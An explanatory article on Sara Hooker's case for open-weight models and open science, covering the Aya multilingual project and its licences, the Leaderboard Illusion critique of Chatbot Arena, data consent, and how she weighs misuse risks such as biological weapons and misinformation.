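# Sara Hooker on open science and open-weight AI models

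## What does Sara Hooker want opened, and why?

Sara Hooker is a computer scientist who works on making AI systems cheaper to build and run, and who argues that too few people get to build them. She grew up in Mozambique and other African countries, according to TIME's profile *Sara Hooker* (2024). She became a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory, and spent time in Ghana while the company was starting a lab there. In June 2022 she became the first head of Cohere For AI, later renamed Cohere Labs, the non-profit research arm of Cohere, a start-up that sells language models to businesses. In 2025 she left Cohere and founded the company Adaption with Sudip Roy, according to a speaker biography, AI Engineer's *Sara Hooker*. Adaption has since raised $50 million on the bet that AI can improve without ever larger models, as Kahn reported in *Former Cohere exec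 Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026). Hooker therefore has a commercial interest in part of the argument that follows.

"Open" can mean several things in AI, and Hooker has pushed for more than one of them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

| Kind of openness | What outsiders gain | What they may still lack |
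|---|---|---|
| Structured access: use or study of a model through a controlled service | Answers from the model, and sometimes the means to test or customise it | The weights, and any guarantee that access will last |
| Open-weight model: weights anyone may download | A model to run and fine-tune on their own machines | The training data, the code, or a licence for every use |
| Open-source model: weights, code and data information under a licence that allows any use | The means to study the model and rebuild it | The compute (computing power) to do so |
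| Open dataset: published training or test data | Material to inspect and reuse | A trained model |
| Open science: research that outsiders can join, check and build on | Know-how, collaborators and a say in the questions | Compute of their own |

Most models that developers advertise as open are only open-weight. Even specialists use the term loosely. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026), for example, counts a model as "fully open" based on its licence alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that information, a university in Maputo can still adapt an open-weight model to local needs, but may never learn which Portuguese texts it was trained on.

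### The argument about participation

Hooker starts from the premise that able people live in many places where few breakthroughs happen. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference, Hooker (2026), in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, showed a map, based on Stanford data, of where significant breakthroughs had come from, and said that "whole sections of the world are completely left out". In an interview two years earlier, Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), she attributed the dominance of the United States, Europe and China to deliberate decisions to build up resources there. She added that even Europe has only a few places with enough technical talent to build large models. Her premise is plausible, but nobody has measured how many people elsewhere would have made breakthroughs given the chance, and a map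 of breakthroughs cannot show it. Hooker relies instead on her own experience of growing up and recruiting outside the usual centres.

Hooker says talented people reach frontier AI research by what she calls, borrowing a friend's phrase, an "unreasonably narrow path". An aspiring researcher has to enter the right PhD programme, preferably under a famous adviser, win one or two important internships, reach the right industry lab and do interesting enough work there. Hooker took this path herself. People who missed a step, or were curious about the wrong problem at the wrong time, had no place at a frontier lab. When someone in the audience asked how to widen access, she put the number of people who know how to train frontier models at "probably less than five thousand in the world". This is an insider's guess, not based on a count. She explained that much of the knowledge is unwritten and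 that researchers pass it on as if to apprentices.

Money further limits who can do this research. Researchers joke about the "GPU poor" and the "GPU rich", after the graphics processors used to train models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, an independent study by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), found that the gap in computing resources between industry and universities coincided with a smaller share of purely academic teams in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. This is a correlation, and it concerns universities and companies rather than poor and rich countries. Still, if limited computing resources hold back well-funded Western universities, they probably hold back a department in Accra too.

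Hooker argues that access matters even to people who already have it, because the cost of investigating a question affects which questions people ask. Her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* made a related point, that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available chips. Her main example is the neural network. GPUs were made for video games, and she told the Carnegie Council that very small research groups spent about ten painful years adapting them to machine learning before the success of 2012 made everyone switch. If only a handful of companies can afford to experiment, and they all buy chips designed for the current kind of model, few people are left to explore ideas that those chips don't suit.

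The effect on languages is more immediate. In the same interview, Hooker said that models served only English and Chinese well because developers had tuned their techniques for those two. A model trained on American data also tends to work poorly for users in Kenya or India, even when they write in English. She illustrated the general problem with Uber in Ghana. When a passenger meant to pay by card, drivers there waited for the passenger to give up rather than cancel the ride themselves. It took her a month to work out that drivers received card earnings only at the end of the week, when they visited the Uber office, and that cancelling would have hurt their ratings. A designer who had never needed to be paid the same day would probably not have thought of this.

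Hooker's remedy is sharing. Open weights let newcomers skip the most expensive stage of training, open datasets provide text that is scarce in most languages, and joint projects let newcomers learn know-how that isn't written down. Her usual example is Aya, Cohere For AI's multilingual project, which involved about 3,000 researchers. She told TIME that Aya was valuable because others could build on it, although GPT-4 and Cohere's own Command R performed better. She also praised Singapore's government for backing a regional model, because the work also builds local expertise.

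Hooker wants weights and data opened so that more people can take part in research. This helps explain how Adaption, which offers a service that automates model training, can serve the same aim without releasing everything. In the 2026 talk, she treated control over a customised model as a slightly different question from whether that model is open source.

### Does size still decide who can compete?

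In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that progress doesn't always go to whoever trains the largest model. If it did, downloadable weights would be of limited use to newcomers. The essay returns to the question of whether bigger is always better, which Hooker (2024) had raised in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that larger models bring shrinking returns in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. She attributes more of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, letting a model reason step by step, giving it documents to consult, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

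Dubach (2026) summarises the evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found compact models beating larger ones increasingly often. The two named comparisons show that a given level of performance takes fewer parameters as methods improve. But because the small model is the newer one in both, they do not show that a small model can match the best large model of its own year, which a small group would need to compete at the frontier.

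Her other line of attack concerns scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and training. In their usual form

L − ε ∝ c^(−γ)

where L is the pre-training loss (how badly the model predicts text), ε is a floor that no amount of training gets below, c is compute and γ is a small positive number. Diminishing returns follow from the formula itself. With γ = 0.05, a value picked for illustration, halving the distance to the floor takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Hooker's complaint is that such laws reliably predict only the loss, while performance on actual tasks follows it irregularly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lends this support, citing a survey which found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. But the same finding is awkward for the people Hooker wants to help. Small experiments are the ones they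 can afford, and the results may not carry over to large models.

A listener at the 2026 talk objected that good small models still depend on large ones to distil from, and that even fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of GPUs. Hooker agreed that distillation helps, that frontier models are still large and that size matters. But she said her claim was that no frontier lab will again quadruple the size of its model for pre-training, because the present architecture has reached its limit, so competition moves to what builders do within that limit. A few months earlier she had made a milder claim to Kahn, that most labs would not quadruple their models each year. A new architecture would change this. She also pointed out that pre-training needs a great many chips in one place, whereas the compute a model uses when answering can be spread across many sites. As a result, she said, "the person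 with the best idea has a higher chance of winning".

If small models learn from large ones, as this reply implies, somebody has to keep paying for the large ones and let others learn from them, which a closed lab can refuse to do. A limit that applies to everyone can also be far beyond what most people can reach. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 350 times as many as Llama-3 8B has.

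The gap between open-weight and closed models offers a partial check. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. On a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap also depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private ones, which suggests that public scores make open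 models look better than they are.

A lag of only months between closed and open models supports the participation argument, because outsiders can study and adapt models that are nearly current. It offers little support for the claim that small groups can now build such models, since Moonshot and Amazon are not small. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

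### Open measurement

Builders outside the largest companies also need a fair way to show that their models are good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which Hooker co-wrote, argued that Chatbot Arena, the most influential ranking, did not give them one. A visitor to the site types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these "battles" into scores, on the assumption that the results are an unbiased sample. The researchers combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

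*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies were privately testing several unnamed variants and publishing only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers saw none from academic labs. The later conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

Private testing can distort a ranking because every measured score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores will on average contain more good luck than a single one. The size of this effect is disputed. The paper's simulation shows a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points from twenty in another, which is inconsistent. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, objected that the result depends on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.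 The gain does depend on the spread, because the best of ten scores on a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the assumed spread doubles the gain. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the live site. Two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, as they do for the other pair, but nobody had claimed that identical copies differ in quality. The experiment shows that a provider can get a choice of scores through chance alone. Arena's better answer is that votes cast after release will even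 out the luck.

The second complaint is that proprietary models received most of the data. Each battle gives a model's owner a new prompt from a real user, which is valuable for training. By the paper's estimate, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Some 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%, and 41 open-source models shared 8.9%. On their busiest days, single models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The organisers had also retired 205 of the 243 models without notice, and 64% of those retired were open-weight or open-source.

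Arena countered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the far lower figure it attributed to the paper left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's own shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether "open" includes open-weight models. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users, which explains the imbalance but doesn't reduce it.

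To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair caveat to the headline figure of a 112% gain, though one would expect this pattern from a model that is learning the test.

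Cohere's own Command and Aya models competed on this leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. They also report four private Cohere variants, all submitted for their experiments. Arena counted nine pre-release Cohere models since January 2025, including vision models, and said this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. The counts cover different periods and leaderboards, so both may be right. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. The absence of academic entries suggests that few outside the big companies knew this or had extra variants to test.

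Arena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. In its reply, Arena did not commit to two further measures that Singh and colleagues had requested, a ban on withdrawing scores and a public cap on private variants, for example three at a time.

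## What has Hooker released, and did it widen who takes part?

Aya is Hooker's largest attempt to put the participation argument into practice. Developers teach a language model to answer requests by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers, and when Aya began, almost all such pairs were in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), which Hooker co-wrote, describes speakers of many smaller languages as caught in a "double bind" because they lack both the data and the compute to improve matters themselves.

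### How volunteers wrote the data

Cohere For AI built a website where anyone fluent in a language could contribute, even with no knowledge of AI. In total, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, including 346 in India, the largest national group. Volunteers called Language Ambassadors led work on particular languages, and people could take on the role at any point in the year-long project. Most discussion took place on the chat service Discord so that people in different time zones could join in, and the monthly meetings were open to all and recorded. The organisers at first accepted only Discord accounts, but added Google log-ins after finding that Discord was blocked or little used in some countries. Contributors were unpaid. They earned points on a public leaderboard and sometimes received a gift in the post, though sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

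A contributor could write a prompt and its answer from scratch, edit an existing pair, or rate someone else's. The site sent new pairs to other speakers of the same language for editing, then sent the edits out for rating. Telugu speakers added as many Sathakams (a traditional form of poetry taught in schools) as they could find. The dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, of which 138,844 were written from scratch and 65,270 were edited. Reviewers gave the pairs written from scratch an average approval of about 81%, compared with 50% for xP3, an earlier collection.

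The work behind these totals was unevenly spread. Contributors were active for five days on average, and the median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did, so a model trained on the Zulu examples learns one person's Zulu. Malagasy had 14,597 pairs and Kurdish had 79. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew because of the fighting in Myanmar.

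Two hundred thousand examples are few for training a large model, so the team also converted existing material. For 44 datasets, fluent speakers wrote templates that turn each record into an instruction and an answer. For example, a news article stored with its summary becomes a request to summarise the article, followed by the summary. The team also machine-translated 19 datasets into 101 languages. The resulting Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, of which the volunteers' own pairs would make up about 0.04%. Willison (2024), in *Aya*, noticed on the day of release that most of the data looked automatically generated.

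Automatic translation introduces errors. One English test question asks whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish, and the software translated "bleak" as the Spanish word for "discouraged". Professional editors corrected the translated test questions in six languages, but nobody could do that for hundreds of millions of training examples.

### What the first model could do

Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, fine-tuned mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, on a mixture of these and other sources. They chose mT5, which they acknowledged was weaker than newer models, because its pre-training covered 101 languages, 51 of which they classed as lower-resourced. Volunteers had contributed enough Wolof for the dataset, but the team had to leave it out of training because mT5's pre-training had not included the language.

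The table gives average accuracy on types of task the researchers kept out of training, and on translated four-option exam questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Languages | Unseen tasks | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 101 | 73.9% | 37.3% |
| mT0 (same base model) | 46 | 72.9% | 31.5% |
| mT0x (mT0's recipe extended by the Aya team) | 101 | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| BLOOMZ (176 billion parameters) | 46 | 65.5% | not tested |
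| Bactrian-X | 52 | 47.3% | not tested |
| Okapi (a separate model per language) | 26 | not tested | 28.8% |

The comparison with mT0x is the most informative because Aya and mT0x both start from mT5 and cover the same languages, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning data. Paid annotators in seven languages also preferred Aya's answers to those of mT0 and mT0x, 77% of the time on average. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because mT0's training data consists largely of classification tasks, and in the languages compared its answers averaged 49 characters, against 310 for Aya. The annotators complained that Aya repeated itself, got facts wrong and made grammatical mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian.

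Most of the tests cover only 10 to 15 languages, mainly well-resourced ones. The best evidence on smaller languages is a translation test in 93 languages, where Aya scored 29.1 into English and 19.0 out of English, compared with 20.2 and 14.5 for mT0x. Aya's training included translation, so these results are weaker evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar request in a language such as Hausa.

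To make the volunteers' writing 10% of the final training mixture, the team had to show the model each example about 12 times. When they raised the share to 25%, average performance was the lowest of the three mixtures they tried, probably because the model saw the same examples more than 30 times. Adding the volunteers' data improved open-ended answers, the kind people want from a chatbot. Most of the gain on unseen tasks came from templates and the removal of poor examples, and most of the gain in translation came from translated data.

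### Later models came with narrower licences

The next model, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages. A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as developers add more, and *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes the change as a choice of depth over breadth. None of the 23 is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa, although African languages had accounted for 27.4% of contributions to the project. Aya 23 left out Malagasy, which had received more examples than any other language. Aya Expanse and Aya Vision, which also takes images, kept the same 23.

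Cohere Labs returned to covering a wide range of languages with Tiny Aya in February 2026, after Hooker had left. The model has 3.35 billion parameters and covers more than 70 languages, including Malagasy, Swahili and Wolof. Hooker is still a co-author of the Tiny Aya paper, which is cited in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of tutoring in African languages. Cohere Labs advertises particularly good results in low-resource languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found the opposite pattern, with strong results in the best-resourced languages and below-par results in low- and mid-resource ones. In Standard Arabic, the base model scored 94.9%, within a point of the best of the 23 base models tested, some of them several times larger. Cohere Labs bases its claim on open-ended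 writing, which is a different skill, so both findings could be right. But anyone choosing Tiny Aya for a low-resource language should test it in that language first.

The licence also changed. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* gives the first model an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and the volunteers' dataset has the same licence. Cohere For AI's *Model Card for Aya-23-8B* switches to CC-BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, and adds an acceptable-use policy. Cohere Labs' *aya-expanse-32b*, *aya-vision-32b*, *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* and *tiny-aya-en-thinker* (a newer reasoning version) set the same terms. Anyone who downloads the Tiny Aya base model has to tick a box promising non-commercial use only.

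Cohere defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The user mrfakename asked, in a post titled *Question* on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, whether a company could still sell a non-commercial model's outputs. Cohere Labs replied that the restriction covers outputs as well as hosting, and that anyone wanting an exception should write to the sales team.

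The later Aya models are therefore open-weight but not open-source, because the standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, rules out such limits on use. Cohere Labs also calls them "open weights" releases on their model cards. When a user objected in a discussion titled *License* that a non-commercial model was not open source, the reply on the lab's behalf did not dispute it. Aya 101 comes much closer to the definition because its licence allows any use and its card names its fine-tuning datasets, but the definition also requires complete training code and a full account of the data.

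The change is awkward for a project built on unpaid work. Cohere made Aya 23 by combining its own Command models with the Aya Collection, and reserves the right to sell the result. The volunteers' licence permits this. It would also allow a competitor in Lagos to train a commercial model on the same data, but the competitor would have to supply the base model, which is the expensive part.

### A researcher in Nairobi

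Suppose a researcher in Nairobi wants to build a Swahili assistant for farmers. It has to work offline, and she hopes to sell it eventually. Aya 23, Expanse and Vision don't support Swahili, so among the Aya models she can choose only Aya 101 or Tiny Aya. She could also pay for an online service such as Cohere's.

| What she wants to do | Aya 101 | Tiny Aya | Paid online service |
|---|---|---|---|
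| Run the model offline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune it | Yes | Yes, for non-commercial purposes | Only if the provider offers it, and the provider keeps the weights |
| Inspect the training data | Largely: the card names the fine-tuning datasets, and the Aya data is public | The card names no datasets | No |
| Sell a product | Yes | Only with Cohere's agreement | Yes, under the provider's terms |

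She may do everything on her list with Aya 101, but it is the oldest and clumsiest of the models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it needs about 26 gigabytes of memory, while Tiny Aya needs about 7 and can run on a phone when compressed. Tiny Aya therefore suits her farmers, but she may not sell it. She could build a prototype on its free weights and then negotiate with Cohere, which also offers the model online, as Cohere's *Tiny Aya* explains. Business customers of the online service sign Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025).

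Even the restricted weights give her some security that an online service would not. The non-commercial licence is irrevocable as long as she keeps to its terms, so her copy of Tiny Aya would remain legal even if Cohere stopped distributing the model.

### Did more people take part?

Author lists are one measure of who took part. The Aya dataset paper has 33 authors, of whom 14 gave the volunteer community as their affiliation, nine came from universities, institutes or other companies, and ten came from Cohere and its lab. Nine of the Aya model paper's 17 authors were also from outside Cohere and its lab. Shivalika Singh, the dataset paper's first author, was one of the community members and later led *The Leaderboard Illusion* with Hooker. For her, at least, an open project was a way into research without the usual PhD and internships. But the 33 authors are only about 1% of the people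 who registered. Most contributors supplied text for a few days, which gave them some say over what a model learns about their language but no experience of training one.

Hooker's lab also supported individuals. It had made more than 150 research grants by February 2025, and its scholars programme let people new to research work alongside the lab's staff. In August 2026 Cohere's website still listed the scholars programme, the grants and the open science community, so they have continued since she left. The scholars programme comes closest to addressing the problem Hooker describes, because it gives scholars both compute and unwritten know-how. It is also the hardest to expand, since each scholar takes up an experienced researcher's time. It is hard to tell from the number of grants alone who received them or whether they could have done the work anyway.

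Other researchers use what the lab released. A later revision of *AfroBench* (2023) includes Aya 101 among the open models it tests on African languages. The study of language heads ran experiments on Aya 23 and used English and Hindi examples from the Aya dataset. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) ran Tiny Aya on local hardware as one of its translators. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) trained Tiny Aya's base model to reason in several languages, although this may be the lab's own work. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites both the Aya dataset and the first Aya model, but a citation is weaker evidence than use. These examples show that the releases are useful to researchers, but not that those researchers were previously shut out.

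People without hardware or skill may get little use from open weights. Fine-tuning Aya 101 took up to 128 of Google's specialised chips, and Aya Expanse 32B needs about 64 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Some Aya volunteers couldn't finish a video call because the power went out. Still, hardware is less of a barrier for small models than it was in 2024. In the translation study, compressed models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters ran on a single consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Tiny Aya is less than half that size. Cohere For AI also published a worked example of fine-tuning Aya 23 with QLoRA, a method that compresses the model and trains only a small add-on. Lack of skill is harder to fix this way, because a notebook teaches someone to run a known recipe but probably not to work out why training failed in a language with little data.

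Download counts suggest that demand is concentrated on a few models, at least within the Aya family. In the summer of 2026 Aya Expanse 32B had 12,074 downloads in a month, Aya 101 had 5,441 and Aya Vision 32B had 267. The nine Tiny Aya versions in Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya* collection had about 13,600 between them, of which the general-purpose model accounted for 64% and the one tuned for West Asian and African languages for 12%. These counts don't measure how many people use the models, since an automated test can download the same model hundreds of times and one copy can serve a whole university. They also leave out the downloader's country, so they don't show whether people in West Asia and Africa downloaded the version tuned for their languages.

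The evidence suggests that Aya brought many people outside the usual centres into making training data, and a small number of them into research. It is unknown whether it produced more researchers than there would otherwise have been. Finding out would mean following the volunteers for several years and comparing them with similar people who didn't join.

### Consent limits what an open dataset can contain

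Hooker also supports data consent, which can conflict with openness. She has spoken in favour of respecting robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated crawlers may collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, found that within a year owners had used these files to close off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Developers who respect those restrictions must leave that text out of open datasets.

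Aya ran into a version of this problem. Üstün and colleagues accepted only datasets whose licences allowed commercial use, and ended up with too many academic exercises, which tend to have short answers. They also had a large set of conversations between people and ChatGPT, but OpenAI's terms forbid training on ChatGPT's replies, so they discarded those and generated new ones with Cohere's Command model. Cohere's terms contain the same ban, so the project needed a special exemption.

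Asking people to write new text solves the consent problem, but only on a small scale. The volunteers' examples used in training come to about 135 million characters. mT5's pre-training used a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them taken from the web without asking the writers. Even if every character counted as a token, the volunteers' text would be more than 7,000 times smaller. For the foreseeable future, a model for Malagasy or Igbo will need web text to learn the basics of the language. Strict consent rules will therefore probably hurt small languages most, because they have less text to begin with. A large company can also pay publishers for permission, which a volunteer project usually can't.

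### Adaption gives customers their own weights

Since leaving Cohere, Hooker has focused less on public releases. When someone at her 2026 talk asked about open-sourcing, she offered a free beta and free computing time. This makes Adaption's tools cheaper to try but doesn't make them open source.

Adaption gives its customers more than an ordinary online service would. According to AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data*, its AutoScientist system adjusts the training data and the training method together, tests the result, and repeats until the result meets the customer's goal. Customers can then download the finished weights and run them wherever they like. This fits the aim Hooker stated when she launched the company, which was to let people "shape and own AI", as quoted in BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. AI Singapore tried the platform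 in a 2026 pilot.

Only the customer receives the weights, though, so nobody else can build on them unless the customer publishes them. Users access AutoScientist itself through a dashboard and a programming interface, a form of structured access. A group in Nairobi could use it to make a Swahili model, keep that model and sell products based on it, but would have to either return to Adaption or learn to do the training itself to repeat the process.

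## How does Hooker weigh the risk of misuse?

At Hooker's 2026 talk, an audience member said that if a lab releases a safe model that anyone can adapt, somebody will make it unsafe. Hooker replied that open source does carry some risk, because making any tool easier to get does. But she said restrictions also limit who gets to participate, and the debate often confuses that issue with the risk of misuse. She called it "a delicate balance" and said people with binary views miss a lot.

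In that answer, Hooker doesn't say how to strike the balance. She came closer to describing a method in earlier statements, although she has never set it out as a formal test. She starts by asking for a threat model, which is an account of who could do harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. In 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that this is how she decides which risks deserve priority. She then asks about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In her 2026 answer, she also weighs the harm of keeping people out of research through restrictions.

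The first two steps resemble a framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed from computer security. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They stress that the incomplete studies are insufficient to show that open models add risk, but aren't wrong for that reason.

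How much risk an open-weight language model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may add little compared with a search engine, but a good deal compared with the same model offered through a service that monitors for abuse. The framework allows either baseline. It doesn't include Hooker's third step, since Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing a model. Hooker is right that a release decision needs this step. But she hasn't estimated how many people a given restriction would exclude, and without even a rough figure, the step could be used to justify almost any release.

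### Biological weapons

Hooker's favourite example of a weak threat model is the fear that language models will help people make biological weapons. She told the Carnegie Council that most of the risk lies in access to laboratories, supplies and technical knowledge, and that the dangerous information is already on the internet. Models might one day make that information easier to find, she said, but an attacker would still need a laboratory and supplies. She wanted research on such risks to continue, and compared it to the study of earthquakes, which deserves some scientists but fewer than medicine does.

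The fullest version of the argument is in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review that Hooker co-wrote. The review looked at four early studies of "uplift", the extra help that a model gives an attacker. Soice and colleagues, the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had each asked people to use a model to plan an attack or gather information for one.

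| Study | Participants | Compared with internet access alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students with no scientific training | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

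These studies are weak evidence for either side. A group of 45 may be too small to reveal a real effect, and the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues also point out that none of the studies went beyond the planning stage of an attack. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later stages. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate biological risk, but added that dismissing the future risk "would be irresponsible". Four of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, which both release open-weight models. Kapoor and Bommasani were also authors, so the review doesn't independently confirm their framework.

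The review also covered specialised AI tools trained on biological data, which it found too unreliable and too short of data to help an attacker much. Researchers have since used one such model, Evo 2, to design new working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. This took expert scientists and a laboratory, as Hooker would expect, but it shows that the tools have improved faster than the review suggested.

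Evidence on language models since 2024 is most relevant to the third of Hooker's obstacles, technical knowledge. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which textbooks often don't cover. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. If a lack of know-how is part of what stops an attacker, a model that can supply it could increase the risk of misuse, even when every fact it draws on is public.

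However, a good score on written questions doesn't mean that a beginner can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. These are about four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial supports Hooker's view that physical work remains a serious obstacle, but it used models from mid-2025 and didn't test people with some training.

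Developers have become less confident than Hooker was. According to the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reported that a month later OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected successors of o3 to reach the company's "high" risk class. These ratings are precautionary, and failing to rule out a risk is much weaker than finding one. They matter for open release because both companies responded with safeguards that work only while the company controls the model.

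Meanwhile, models of similar general ability were already available to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4, but nobody had to show that it was less dangerous before DeepSeek released it.

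### Misinformation and sexual imagery

In the 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, Hooker called misinformation her main concern, because models now write text that readers can't tell from a person's. She said the text alone is not a high risk but becomes one when it spreads through social platforms where nobody can trace its origin. People also judge a message by who sends it. Her example was a phone call telling voters that their polling place has moved, which works because the caller seems to have authority. For this reason she doubted a suggestion raised by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that showing people some fake material would teach them to resist the rest.

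One proposed remedy is watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in a model's output so that others can trace it. Hooker compared current watermarks to "Band-Aid stickers". They may help identify a fake photo of a classmate made by a teenager who doesn't know the signal is there. But people running an organised campaign know to look for the signal, and can remove it or use a model that never adds one. Open weights make watermarks easier to avoid, because whoever runs the model also controls the software around it.

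Hooker asks those who worry about biological weapons to show what a model adds to the risk, but she hasn't shown this for misinformation. It is harder to show there than her confidence suggests. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that investigators may know that someone is interfering in an election without knowing who, or whether they used a language model. The disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues examined offered no evidence of marginal risk either. Hooker may be right to treat the two risks differently, since a propagandist needs no laboratory and can use the text at once. But that would mean accepting a plausible threat model as enough for misinformation while asking for more evidence on biological weapons.

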